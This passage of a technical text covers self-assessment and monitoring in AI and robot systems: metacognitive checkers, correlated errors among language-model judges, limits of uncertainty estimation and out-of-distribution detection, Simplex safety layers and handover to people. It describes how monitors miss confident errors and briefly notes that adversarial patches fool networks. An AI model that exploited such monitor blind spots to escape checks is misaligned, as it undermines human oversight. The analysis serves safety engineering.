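Later versions of SOFAI relied less on confidence. In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024), a language model was asked to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The metacognitive module scored each attempt by the share of connections whose ends had different colours, so 10 correct connections out of 12 scored 0.83. It then listed any conflicts and prompted the model to try again. If the model stopped improving, the module called a conventional search program. This system had a 10.5% higher success rate than the search program alone and was up to 30% faster.

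In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the search program with a slower language model that reasons at length. Both models had 8 billion parameters, and the fast one could make up to 15 attempts. SOFAI solved 42% of colouring problems with 25 points, while the slow model alone solved 2%. SOFAI also repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the slow model.

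These are large improvements, and the system clearly depends on the monitor, which determines when an answer is good enough. But the monitor checks answers against exact rules or tests rather than using a learned estimate of the model's reliability. The comparison was also uneven, because the fast model received a failing test and its expected output after a failed repair, while the slow model on its own received no such feedback. Repairs were scored on the same set of tests that supplied the feedback.

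Repeated attempts with an exact checker can help a great deal even without feedback. If a model had a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 79% of problems within 15 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The attempts in this experiment weren't independent, but the calculation shows why the slow model should have had the same number of attempts and the same checker.

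### When monitoring is worth its cost

Monitoring is most likely to help when conditions change, errors have serious consequences and the system has a better option to switch to. The main objection is that giving the same resources to the module that performs the task might help as much.

Suppose the robot's camera module makes 100 errors in 1,000 images. An engineer can either enlarge the module, which reduces the errors to 80, or build a monitor of the same size. The monitor flags 150 images, including 70 of the errors. The table gives the total loss. Each error counts as 1 unless stated otherwise.

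| Response to a flagged image | Original camera module | Larger camera module | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a laser that is right 90% of the time on these images | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| Use a laser that is right 50% of the time on these images | 100 | 80 | 105 |
| Call a person, at a loss of 0.05 per call | 100 | 80 | 37.5 |
| Call a person, but an error costs only 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 10.5 |

The monitor is equally accurate in all four rows. Using it is the best choice when the laser is accurate or errors are serious, and the worst when the laser is inaccurate or errors are minor. The camera is right on 80 (53%) of the 150 flagged images, so switching to the laser for those images reduces errors only if the laser is right on more than 80 of them.

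Changing conditions can strengthen the case for a monitor, because a camera module trained on old images may start making new errors. But the monitor has to detect those errors too, and learned probes often lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Xie's changing world also had serious errors, since the penalty for being caught by a predator was five times the reward for a piece of food. Low confidence changed how much an agent explored while learning, but the agent had no better way of avoiding predators to switch to.

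The equal-parameters objection is strongest for small systems. Xie's larger network had about 45% more connections than the basic agent, but Gnosis adds only about 5 million parameters to a language model with 1.7 billion, an increase of 0.3%. Using those parameters to enlarge the language model itself would probably make little difference to its answers, whereas in Gnosis they can produce accurate confidence estimates.

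A fair comparison has to match computing time as well as parameters. SOFAI's checker is a short program, but it can lead to 15 runs of a language model. To test whether the combination is worth building, researchers could also compare the navigation version with a single solver that gets the same total time.

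## Who checks the monitor

A monitor can be wrong too, so it seems to need checking as much as the module it watches. Minsky accepted this when he added a C-brain to watch the B-brain. As an objection to self-assessment, the argument runs:

1. A learned module can fail without any outward sign.
2. A module that can fail in this way needs a monitor.
3. The monitor is also a learned module.
4. Therefore, the monitor needs a monitor, which needs another, without end.

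The argument succeeds if the goal is to rule out every undetected failure, which no finite system can do. Engineers usually want something weaker, such as fewer than one undetected error in 1,000 images, so the chain of monitors can stop wherever the error rate is low enough. The second premise fails if something other than a monitor can reveal the module's errors, and the third fails if the monitor is an ordinary program.

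### Easier tasks and simpler monitors

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, as in He and colleagues' number puzzle. This is rarely true of perception. If the camera module misses a person in dark clothes and reports a clear corridor, a monitor that receives the same image has to detect the person, which is the task the camera module failed.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges, marking other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against each judge's own answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

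A monitor can also be simple enough to verify. Suppose a rule stops the robot when the camera's and the laser's distances differ by more than 1 metre. An engineer can prove that the program follows this rule for every pair of readings, so the program needs no monitor of its own. But the proof doesn't show that the rule is good. If both sensors fail to detect a thin cable across the corridor, the robot will hit it even though the program follows the rule correctly.

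### A second monitor of the same kind

Suppose the camera module makes errors on 10% of images. A monitor that misses one in ten of these errors leaves 1% of all images with an undetected error. A monitor trained on the same data as the camera module might miss six in ten, leaving 6%.

A second monitor helps only with errors that the first one missed, whether it examines the images or the first monitor's verdicts. Let e be the module's error rate, s the share of its errors that no monitor of this kind can detect, and m the chance that a monitor misses one of the others. If the monitors' misses are otherwise independent, k monitors leave

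undetected errors = e × (s + (1 − s) × mᵏ)

With e = 0.1, s = 0.5 and m = 0.2, one monitor misses 60% of the errors. The table compares this case with one where each monitor also misses 60%, but independently of the others.

| Number of monitors | Undetected, independent misses | Undetected, half of errors hidden from all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.04% |
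| 10 | 0.06% | 5.0% |

The second monitor of the same kind removes only 0.8 points, and no number of them gets below 5%. Each one may also add false alarms. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to stop adding monitors of this kind, but they don't show that few errors remain.

Experiments on people give mixed support for a third level that evaluates confidence. In *Think twice*, participants rated their confidence in a visual judgment and then had to give a second, different rating. The average of the two separated right from wrong judgments better than the first rating did. But *Knowing that you know that you know?* found that people can judge the quality of their own confidence ratings better than chance by using a simple rule based on how extreme the ratings are. Success at such judgments therefore doesn't prove that a separate process is evaluating confidence.

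### Measuring and reducing shared errors

To measure shared errors, an engineer runs both monitors on cases with known answers and compares how often both miss an error with how often they would if their misses were independent:

shared misses = P(both miss) − P(first misses) × P(second misses)

For the two similar monitors above, the difference is 0.52 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.16. It would be 0 for independent monitors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same kind of difference for pairs of language-model judges.

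The less accurate of two candidates may be the better second monitor, because it may catch more of the errors that the first monitor misses. Suppose the first monitor misses 60 of 100 errors. Monitor X misses 40 of the 100, all of them among those 60, so X and the first monitor together miss 40. Monitor Y misses 50, but only 30 of them are among the 60, so Y and the first monitor together miss 30.

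Language models share many errors. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. A stronger monitor from another company may therefore still make many of the same errors as the model it checks.

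A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models as judges of written work. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used more computation. A second decision model, from another company, also shared errors with the language models. It is unclear from the data whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions among the human raters.

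Giving the monitor different information from the module is more promising than giving it a different design. The laser can expose a camera error because its reading doesn't depend on the camera's training images. An engineer can also train the monitor on errors from other buildings and seasons, and on mistakes the module made with high confidence.

Disagreement between judges can reveal some failures without anyone knowing the right answers. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 40 of 100 items, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 20 or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms* builds on this kind of logical consistency check, which can't detect errors on which the judges agree.

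### Checking the monitor against outcomes

The monitor that misses 60% of the errors accepts about 960 of 1,000 images if it raises no false alarms, and 60 of those are wrong. If a person checks 200 accepted images at random, they will find about 12 errors. With the monitor that misses only 10%, they would find about 2. A person can therefore identify the worse monitor from a modest sample, without a third module.

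Measuring rare errors takes far more checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted images are wrong, a person would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. The person may also make mistakes, but a triggered bumper or a missed delivery doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the image.

People need such feedback too. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) found that participants performed equally well with and without feedback, but underestimated their performance without it.

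Checking a monitor against outcomes is the best answer to the regress of monitors checking monitors, because it uses evidence about the world instead of another monitor. However, these checks cover only conditions the robot has already met.

### Why a loss function doesn't teach a network what it doesn't know

A system might need less outside checking if a module could estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. One possible method is for the module to output a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability, with the spread representing this uncertainty. For a coin known to be fair, all the weight should be on 0.5, while for a coin with an unknown bias, the weight should be spread from 0 to 1.

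Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined the usual way of training such networks. It averages an ordinary loss L₁ over the network's distribution Q:

L₂(Q, y) = average of L₁(p, y) over probabilities p drawn from Q

Here y is the observed outcome, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If L₁ is the squared error and p̄ is the average of Q, then

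L₂(Q, y) = (p̄ − y)² + variance of Q

Training removes any spread because spread increases the loss. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, the loss is lowest when the network is certain that the probability of heads is exactly 2/3, as certain as it would be after three million tosses.

Many methods therefore add a penalty, with strength λ, for departing from an even spread. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which could be at most 9.97 bits. After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with no penalty, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. After 100,000 tosses, the three values were 0, 1.6 and 4.9. The reported uncertainty depended heavily on the engineer's choice of λ. Bengs and colleagues also proved that too small a penalty produces false certainty and that too large a penalty leaves uncertainty that no amount of data can remove, though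 their proofs may not rule out a range of values in between.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) asks whether any other loss could work. If a learner believes Q but reports R, its expected loss is

S(R, Q) = average of L₂(R, y), with p drawn from Q and then y drawn from p

An honest report of uncertainty should have a lower expected loss than any other report. No loss based only on the report and the observed outcome can guarantee this. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another knows nothing about its bias. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. If reporting "certainly fair" is better for one, it is also better for the other, so their two honest reports cannot both have the lowest expected loss.

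The 2023 theorems are also meant to rule out losses under which honesty merely does no worse than misreporting, but one set of their conditions is too broad as stated. With two classes, the loss (p̄ − y)² meets these conditions. An honest report never does worse under this loss, but the loss ignores the spread, so it gives no reason to report the spread honestly.

These limits apply to losses that compare a distribution with one outcome at a time. They still allow a network to learn an accurate probability of being right, which ordinary losses reward. Bengs and colleagues conclude that estimating epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which probabilities are plausible. A wrong assumption can make the estimate wrong.

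A spread that doesn't faithfully represent a network's uncertainty may still be useful. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe the spread as a relative measure, so it might rank inputs by uncertainty even though its size has no fixed meaning. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they sometimes work well despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

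### Two labels for the same input

Two tosses of the same coin can help distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands the same way up, but one toss can't. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. For every X-ray in a group, a model gives a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. If one doctor labels each X-ray, the labels are split evenly in both cases, but if two doctors label each one independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous X-rays and none of the clear ones.

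Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks on such pairs. The network predicts the first label, then "cheats" by seeing it before predicting the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, the first label doesn't help. The amount of cheating for an answer y is

V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

where p(y) is the probability of y as the first label, and p(y | y) is its probability as the second when the first was also y. For the ambiguous X-rays, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the mixture of clear ones, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the variance of the true probability among inputs that the network can't tell apart.

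This doesn't contradict Bengs and colleagues, because each prediction is now compared with two outcomes instead of one. The labels must be independent, however. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained with only one label per input can estimate total uncertainty but can't divide it into noise and lack of knowledge. Some outcomes also happen only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out about a patient's health.

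Paired labels can also be used to check the uncertainty estimate itself. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how far a reported variance is from the true one, and to correct it after training. With n pairs, the measurement error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This guarantee requires adding a little random noise to the network's outputs.

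Even a correct variance doesn't help an engineer decide which output to accept. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that if a network's distributions are calibrated, their spread adds no information about the outcome once their average is known. Two outputs that average 0.5 are right equally often, whatever their spreads. The spread does help an engineer decide whether more data or another sensor could improve the prediction.

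### Why no detector recognises every unfamiliar input

Calibration on familiar data guarantees nothing about inputs of a new kind, so a system may also need a detector for those. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending their 2022 conference paper, ask when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. If a share α of future inputs is unfamiliar, learning is possible only if

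lowest error overall = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

The left side requires one detector for all inputs. The right side allows a different detector for each kind.

Suppose 20% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable plain white views. The right side is 0 because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar images. But if α is 0.5, any single detector is wrong on at least 10% of all images.

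The training images don't reveal α, and adding more familiar images wouldn't help. If α is 0.1, accepting white views gives the lowest error, 2%. If α is 0.9, rejecting them gives an error of 2%, while accepting them gives 18%. No detector can be best in both cases.

Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for detectors that rank inputs by familiarity, and for some cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the second result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that non-overlap alone isn't enough to make detection learnable, even for detectors of unlimited complexity. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be a rare view of something familiar or something new.

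These results rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but some kinds may still be detectable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a detector can be learned if unfamiliar inputs lie more than some fixed distance from all familiar ones. It can also be learned without a minimum distance if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probability of at least one of the two kinds varies smoothly from input to input. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Fang and colleagues expect detection to work for images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

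### The first snow

Suppose the delivery robot starts crossing a courtyard. Its camera module and learned monitor have trained only on images from dry weather. After the first snowfall, a drift blocks the path. The camera module mistakes the smooth white surface for bright concrete and outputs "clear" with a confidence of 0.97. The monitor was never trained on an error caused by snow, and its estimate is 0.96.

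*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts a real car failure. Commentators similarly attributed it to extremely rare circumstances and pointed to the need for "uncertainty on uncertainty".

| Estimate | Could it raise an alarm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's output probability | Perhaps | Only if the drift also resembles a blocked path |
| Learned monitor | Perhaps | Only if its internal signals resemble those of earlier errors |
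| Agreement among camera networks | Perhaps | They may differ on new inputs, but all learned from dry images |
| Distance from training images | Perhaps | Only if snow looks different in the features it compares |
| Camera against laser | Probably | The laser beam reflects off the drift |
| Predicted against measured movement | Yes, but late | The wheels slip once the robot reaches the snow |

How well the distance estimate detects snow depends on the kind of snow. Suppose 95% of dry images lie within 3 units of their nearest neighbour in the training data. An image of falling snow might be 8 units away and raise an alarm. The snowdrift might be only 2.5 units from a picture of bright concrete, so it would pass. Falling snow fits the condition under which Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable, while the snowdrift is closer to the white views that no detector can separate.

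Paired labels wouldn't help on the first day of snow, because people would have labelled only dry scenes. A thermometer could help if an engineer had thought of snow and told the robot to stay indoors below freezing. The laser can help even if nobody foresaw snow, although falling flakes may cause false echoes and unnecessary stops.

Even if the laser detects the drift, similar estimates from other sources can outweigh its warning if the higher module counts each one separately. Suppose the camera, the learned monitor and an ensemble of camera networks give "clear" probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and a check against the laser gives 0.20. The average of all four is 0.77, so a robot with a threshold of 0.75 drives into the drift. But the first three estimates all depend on the same dry-weather images. If the higher module counts them as one source, with a probability of 0.96, the average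 falls to 0.58 and the robot stops.

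## What self-assessment offers for human control

When the delivery robot stops in front of the snowdrift, someone has to find out why and get it moving again. How easy this is depends on the robot's controllability: the extent to which people can see which part of a system is acting, change or stop that part, and predict the effect. Control engineers use the word in a narrower mathematical sense, for whether inputs can steer a system from any state to any other.

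### Reliable but not controllable, and the reverse

Reliability and controllability are separate properties. A sealed robot might deliver 999 parcels in 1,000 correctly but accept no commands after it leaves the mail room. If a gas leak closes a corridor during a trip, nobody can reroute it. A clumsy robot might get lost on one trip in five but have a screen that shows which module is steering, a switch for each sensor, and a stop button that works within half a second. A company would probably choose the sealed robot for routine deliveries, but it would want the clumsy robot's controls while testing new software.

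A switch gives people little control if they can't predict what it does. Suppose staff turn off the camera because of glare and expect the robot to slow down. If the camera module was the only module that detected people, the robot may speed up instead, because it now detects nobody in its way. An engineer can look for such surprises by asking staff to predict the effect of each switch before they use it. The stop button needs the same test, since a robot that stops in a fire doorway may block the way out.

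Sometimes people can stop a system but not redirect it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) put a safety layer above TransFuser++, a network that turns camera and laser data directly into driving commands. The safety layer could brake the simulated car but couldn't get the network to plan a way around an obstacle, because the network had no input for such an instruction.

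### Why a reflective design might help

There are three reasons to expect more human control over a reflective system, meaning one with monitors and higher modules, though each has a serious objection. Modules localise faults, so people can find and replace the part that failed. People can tell from confidence estimates when to step in. And they can act on all the lower modules through a single higher one.

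Modules that learned together may depend on each other's hidden codes, so replacing one can cause errors in another. Suppose the camera module passes two numbers to the route planner, and training has made the first rise with glare and the second rise as an obstacle gets closer. An engineer then trains a more accurate camera module, but the meanings of its two numbers are swapped. The planner now steers around glare and into obstacles, although both modules work well on their own.

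The remedy is an interface with a fixed meaning. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, studied controllers that choose an action from the current input alone. In effect, they define a module as a group of parts that has a single interface to everything else. They proved that changing such a module has no wider effects than changing a single action, so an engineer can verify the change locally. In their example, they replaced parts of a solar-powered drone's controller and rechecked only those parts. But the proof applies to controllers with an explicit structure, where a part might return only "success", "failure" or "running", and a list of learned features has no such fixed meaning.

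Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend interfaces for learned parts that specify units, coordinates, uncertainty and the conditions under which an output should hold. But a fixed interface leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee. If the camera module can output only distances, it can't signal to the planner that the floor is wet.

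A person who steps in only when a system reports low confidence may miss the errors that matter most, because the system can be confident and wrong. Suppose the camera module makes 40 errors in 1,000 images. In 30 of them it reports an obstacle that isn't there, and in 10 it misses a person. A monitor flags 27 of the false obstacles but only 2 of the missed people. It catches 29 of the 40 errors, but someone who steps in only after a flag will fail to protect 8 of the 10 people. Serious errors may be hard to flag because they are rare in the training data. An attacker can also cause them deliberately. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that a printed patch placed in a scene can make a network give a wrong output with very high confidence.

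**Acting through a higher module.** If all commands pass through one higher module, its failure affects everything below it, and people lose their means of correcting the failure. A second copy of the same software doesn't help against a design fault, because both copies contain it. *GURU* (2026) reports that such faults are the nuclear industry's main worry about digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. According to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical systems, argued that reliability depends less on how different the designs are than on having one simple, reliable component for the critical functions. On the delivery robot, this could be a stop button that cuts the motors' power without passing through any network. People could then use the higher module as a convenient place to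 intervene without depending on it.

### Layers that suppress other layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) described an early way to overrule a lower module without a central controller. He built a robot's controller in layers, each adding a behaviour. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching objects, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer was made of small modules that sent each other messages along wires.

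A higher layer could suppress a module's input, replacing the usual message with its own, or inhibit a module's output, blocking the message. Either effect lasted for a fixed time after each signal.

For example, a module called Runaway in the lowest layer normally turned the robot away from anything close. Every ten seconds or so, the wandering layer generated a new direction, adjusted it for nearby obstacles, temporarily suppressed Runaway's command and sent the result in its place. If the wandering layer crashed, its messages stopped, the suppression ran out, and Runaway's commands got through again. The lower layer had worked throughout and needed no information about the layer above.

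This protects the robot when a higher layer stops sending directions, but not when it keeps sending bad ones. A separate module in the lowest layer of Brooks's robot gave some protection against bad directions by halting the robot whenever the sonar detected something straight ahead. The evidence is informal. The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room, and with only the lowest layer running, two people could herd it through doors.

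A person with a remote control could serve as one more layer on top. Their commands would replace the robot's own while they were steering, and the robot would resume when they let go. Seeing which part is acting would be harder, because no module has an overview and messages sometimes get lost. A designer would have to add a display of which wires are currently suppressing others. The higher layers also take over because the designer gave them priority, without estimating how reliable the lower ones are.

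### How Simplex switches controllers

In Brooks's robot, the more capable layers overrule the simpler ones. The Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in 2001, reverses this priority. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting method but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast method reorder the items but not add, remove or alter any, and then check that the result is in order, which is easy. If the result is wrong or late, the slow method sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

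Most commands to a machine have no such simple test of correctness. Simplex instead tests whether the machine would still be recoverable after a command, meaning in a state from which a simple, verified backup controller can keep it safe. In each control step, a decision module does the following:

1. It reads the machine's state, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It receives the action that the learned controller proposes.
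3. It predicts the state that would follow from that action.
4. If that state is recoverable, it lets the action through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the delivery robot's backup controller simply brakes, at 1 metre per second per second. The braking distance from speed v is

braking distance = v² / (2a)

where a is the deceleration. At 1 metre per second it is 0.5 metres. If the robot has to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, a state at that speed is recoverable when the gap is at least 0.7 metres.

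The robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.85 metres from a cart, and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The learned controller proposes to keep going. This would leave a gap of 0.75 metres, so the action goes through. At the next step the learned controller proposes the same action, which would reduce the gap to 0.65 metres. The backup takes over while the gap is still 0.75 metres, and the robot stops 0.25 metres from the cart. If the learned controller had proposed slowing to 0.9 metres per second, the gap would have been 0.655 metres and the required gap 0.605 metres, so the learned controller would have stayed in control.

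This calculation doesn't use the learned controller's confidence, so the decision would be the same at 0.99 or 0.01. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept all others, so the learned controller may choose a poor route as long as the backup can still save the robot.

The safety check still depends on measurements and on a model of the robot. At a glass door, the laser may measure a clear path of 6 metres, and the decision module will let the robot drive into the glass. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the braking distance at 1 metre per second is 1 metre, and a robot that starts braking 0.75 metres from the cart will hit it. The backup also has to run on time and be unaffected by faults in the unverified software. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated parts of one chip, and showed on a pendulum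 and a small rover that the backup could take over when the network failed.

Boeing's 777 airliner uses a similar principle, according to Sha. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which are simpler and well understood.

### Returning control to the network

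In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) made re-enabling automatic and used each takeover by the backup controller to train the network.

The network should get control back only once the robot is well inside the recoverable region, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate every few steps. For a rover with distance sensors, Phan and colleagues required enough room for several steps at full speed followed by full braking before returning control. With a top speed of 1 metre per second, five steps of a tenth of a second and the figures above, the delivery robot's network would get control back once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 metres away. Until then, the backup turns the robot in a safe direction and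 drives it slowly away.

While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that the machine doesn't carry out. The system simulates what each would have done and gives the unrecoverable ones a large penalty. On a balancing task, networks trained on the backup's actions still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained on their own proposals, with the unrecoverable ones penalized, did so in none. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nonetheless recommends learning from the backup's actions, because this avoids the simulation.

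Phan and colleagues started the simulated rover from 10,000 random positions, and the backup took over in 456 runs. After retraining, the network alone would have needed rescuing in 0.8% of runs, down from 10%, and 97% of runs reached the target, up from 86.5%. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so the figures don't show how much the rover would improve in a new building.

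Their second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only switch the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received. It therefore has to take over before the dose becomes too large, not when blood sugar is already low. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from all 1,000 to none, but the researchers had deliberately under-trained the network at the start.

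Automatic return saves people work, but it also takes away a decision they used to make. A company could leave that decision to people in serious cases, for instance by requiring someone to re-enable the network after three takeovers in an hour.

### Run-time assurance on a real robot

Run-time assurance covers methods that check an unverified component while it is working and overrule it if necessary. *GURU* reports its use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

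In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The decision module checked every proposed action against one or two verified backup controllers. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering commands to provoke takeovers.

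In 4,000 simulated runs with an ideal model of the robot, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 metres. The real robot needed a longer prediction. The table shows its largest deviation, in metres, from circular paths.

| Prediction | One backup (worse of two tested) | Two backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 | 1.96 |
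| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 | 0.58 |

A proof of safety therefore applies only as far as the model matches the machine. Predicting further ahead compensated for the mismatch but led to earlier takeovers, which leave the main controller less freedom. Using two backups also caused problems at 0.5 seconds, where the deviations beyond 1 metre occurred when the robot switched directly to the faster backup. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well within the 50 available per step.

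Instead of switching, a system could average the commands of both controllers and give the backup more weight as danger grows, but Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can cancel out. If the learned controller steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. Zheng and colleagues describe another alternative, shielding, which modifies or rejects single actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. They recommend separating capability from authority, so that a learned controller may propose any action but can act only while the conditions for its safe use hold. Those conditions can include uncertainty estimates, but a threshold that engineers set from tests does not guarantee safety.

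Simple backups are often too cautious. Bansal and colleagues tested a safety layer that used only laser data and braked for any obstacle close to the car. When an undetected obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, this layer stopped the simulated car in nine of ten runs. When the layer also received the learned network's estimate of the lanes, the car reached the end of the route in seven of ten runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone, but both versions of the safety layer always stopped it.

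Safety layers are normally forbidden to use learned outputs, because errors in those outputs could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues proved that a safety layer can use a learned output and keep its original guarantee if the output comes from a function independent of the one it protects. When the layer uses lane detection to protect against obstacle detection errors, the guarantee doesn't cover cases where both functions fail, and the risk rises. Suppose a lane error leads directly to a dangerous action with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error makes the safety layer fail with probability 0.5. With both errors present, their formulas give a risk of 0.92 without a safety layer, 0.20 with the original layer and 0.56 with the layer that uses lanes. The extra risk is large in this example, although they describe it as marginal. Because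 the two functions read the same sensors, a single cause such as glare could also produce both errors.

Bansal and colleagues also sent the safety layer's constraints back to a planner that could accept them. In a different simulator, the car then completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough. They ran no comparison without the constraints in that simulator, so part of this result may be due to the planner itself. Still, redirecting a planner keeps the car moving where a safety layer that can only brake would leave it stopped in the road.

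### Handing over to a person

A verified backup can take over within one control step. A person needs much longer, and deferral to a person works only if the system allows for that time. If someone needs t seconds to notice an alert, understand it and respond, a robot that keeps moving at speed v needs a warning distance of

warning distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With t = 8 seconds, a speed of 1 metre per second and the same brakes as before, the robot has to detect a problem 8.5 metres ahead. If it detects a doubtful glass door only 4 metres ahead, the person has 3.5 seconds. The robot could slow to 0.4 metres per second, which would give them almost 10 seconds, or stop before calling them. A drone can't simply stop its motors, but it may be able to hover. In each case, a simple controller has to keep the machine safe until the person is ready.

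The person also needs to be able to act on the message. "Confidence 0.62" is hard to act on. A more useful message would be: "The laser and the camera disagree about a door 4 metres ahead. The robot has stopped. Check the video and choose 'open' or 'closed'." It identifies the modules involved, what the robot is doing and what the person should decide. If the robot will act on its own after a delay, the message should also state how long the delay is. Zheng and colleagues similarly call for perception modules to output the supporting evidence, the uncertainty, and the place and time to which the output applies, along with a label such as "pedestrian".

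Showing users a system's confidence doesn't ensure that they use it well. Ji and colleagues warn that users may overlook a confidence signal, misread it or trust it too much. They cite research on how people rely on automated advice, which found that the effect depends on the task, the effort of checking, people's incentives and their existing beliefs. A display that helps radiologists might therefore not help a guard watching twenty robots. Some interfaces reduce overreliance by making people think before they accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first, but this takes more effort and can slow the work.

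A confidence display can make people worse at catching the most serious errors. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged only 2 of the 10 images with a missed person. Suppose staff watching the video without flags would spot 6 of the 10. If the flags lead them to check only the flagged images, they will spot at most 2. To evaluate the display, an engineer should measure how many errors people correct and how many right outputs they overrule, both with and without the display, and count confident errors separately.

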